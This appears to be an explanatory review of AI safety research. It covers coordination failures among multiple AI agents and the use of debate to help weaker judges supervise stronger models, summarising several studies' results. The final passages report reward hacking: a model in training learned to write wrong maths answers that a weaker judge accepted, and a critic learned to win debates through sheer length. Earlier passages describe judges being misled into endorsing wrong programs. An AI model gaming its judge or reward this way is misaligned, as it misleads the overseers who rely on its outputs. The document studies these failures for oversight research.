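In the group orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

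Communication often failed even when agents sent the right message. In at least 94% of completed group orders and bookings, the request had gone to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47% to 67% of cases did that agent have the request in its context when it placed the order. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

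The researchers reran order and booking episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the reruns succeeded. But 45.5% succeeded without any change, so most of the apparent recovery was due to chance.

In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator apparently didn't receive those instructions, and might have improved with them too.

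These experiments show that adding agents can create failures that a single agent wouldn't have. Judging a multi-agent product by how well each agent serves its own user would miss those failures. The experiments don't test a second model as a checker, since each agent had its own user to serve.

### Debate as help for a weaker judge

Safety researchers have also proposed using debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which may eventually be necessary. In this version, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The test measures the judge's accuracy rather than the debaters'.

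The standard control for debate is a single adviser, called a consultant, which argues for one answer and which the judge may question. Comparing debate with a consultant, rather than with an unaided judge, shows whether hearing an opponent helps the judge more than advice alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judges had to answer questions about it without seeing it. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story.

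| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both formats had the same total word limit, so the judges in debates didn't simply get more text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

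The adviser in these comparisons was a weak control, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would score 50%, whereas in a debate someone always defends the right answer. Kenton and colleagues also tested a fairer control, in which the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges believed this adviser equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a debater made the choice instead, judges followed wrong choices less often, but they also accepted right choices slightly less often.

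Hidden information seems to matter because debaters can supply it to the judge. If a question depends on one sentence in a long story, the debater with the right answer can quote it, and the software confirms that the quotation is real. An adviser defending the wrong answer will leave that sentence out. When the judge can already see all the evidence, the debaters can only help it reason, and a weak judge may not be able to tell good reasoning from bad.

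Elasky and Nakasako tested this harder case in February 2026 on coding problems and visual puzzles. Debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were wrong. Debate did worse than single or paired advisers in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any arguments worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

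The main problem was missed errors. When GPT-5-nano judged pairs of programs written by a stronger model, it endorsed wrong programs 30% of the time without arguments, 39% with separate advisers and 90% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters answering each other's objections made the judge think one of them had to be right. This is a serious failure for a safety method because the judge is most needed when both models are wrong.

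A follow-up, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate made the judge better at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. On coding tasks, adding a second adviser helped less than debate did, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement there.

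Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic had no such advantage and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is easy to test before building a system. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit of multiple rounds of argument.

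People may make better use of debates than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people given a single adviser barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower and finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people per experiment, the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

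Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging individual answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic arguing against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic needed a strict word limit because in early trials it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.
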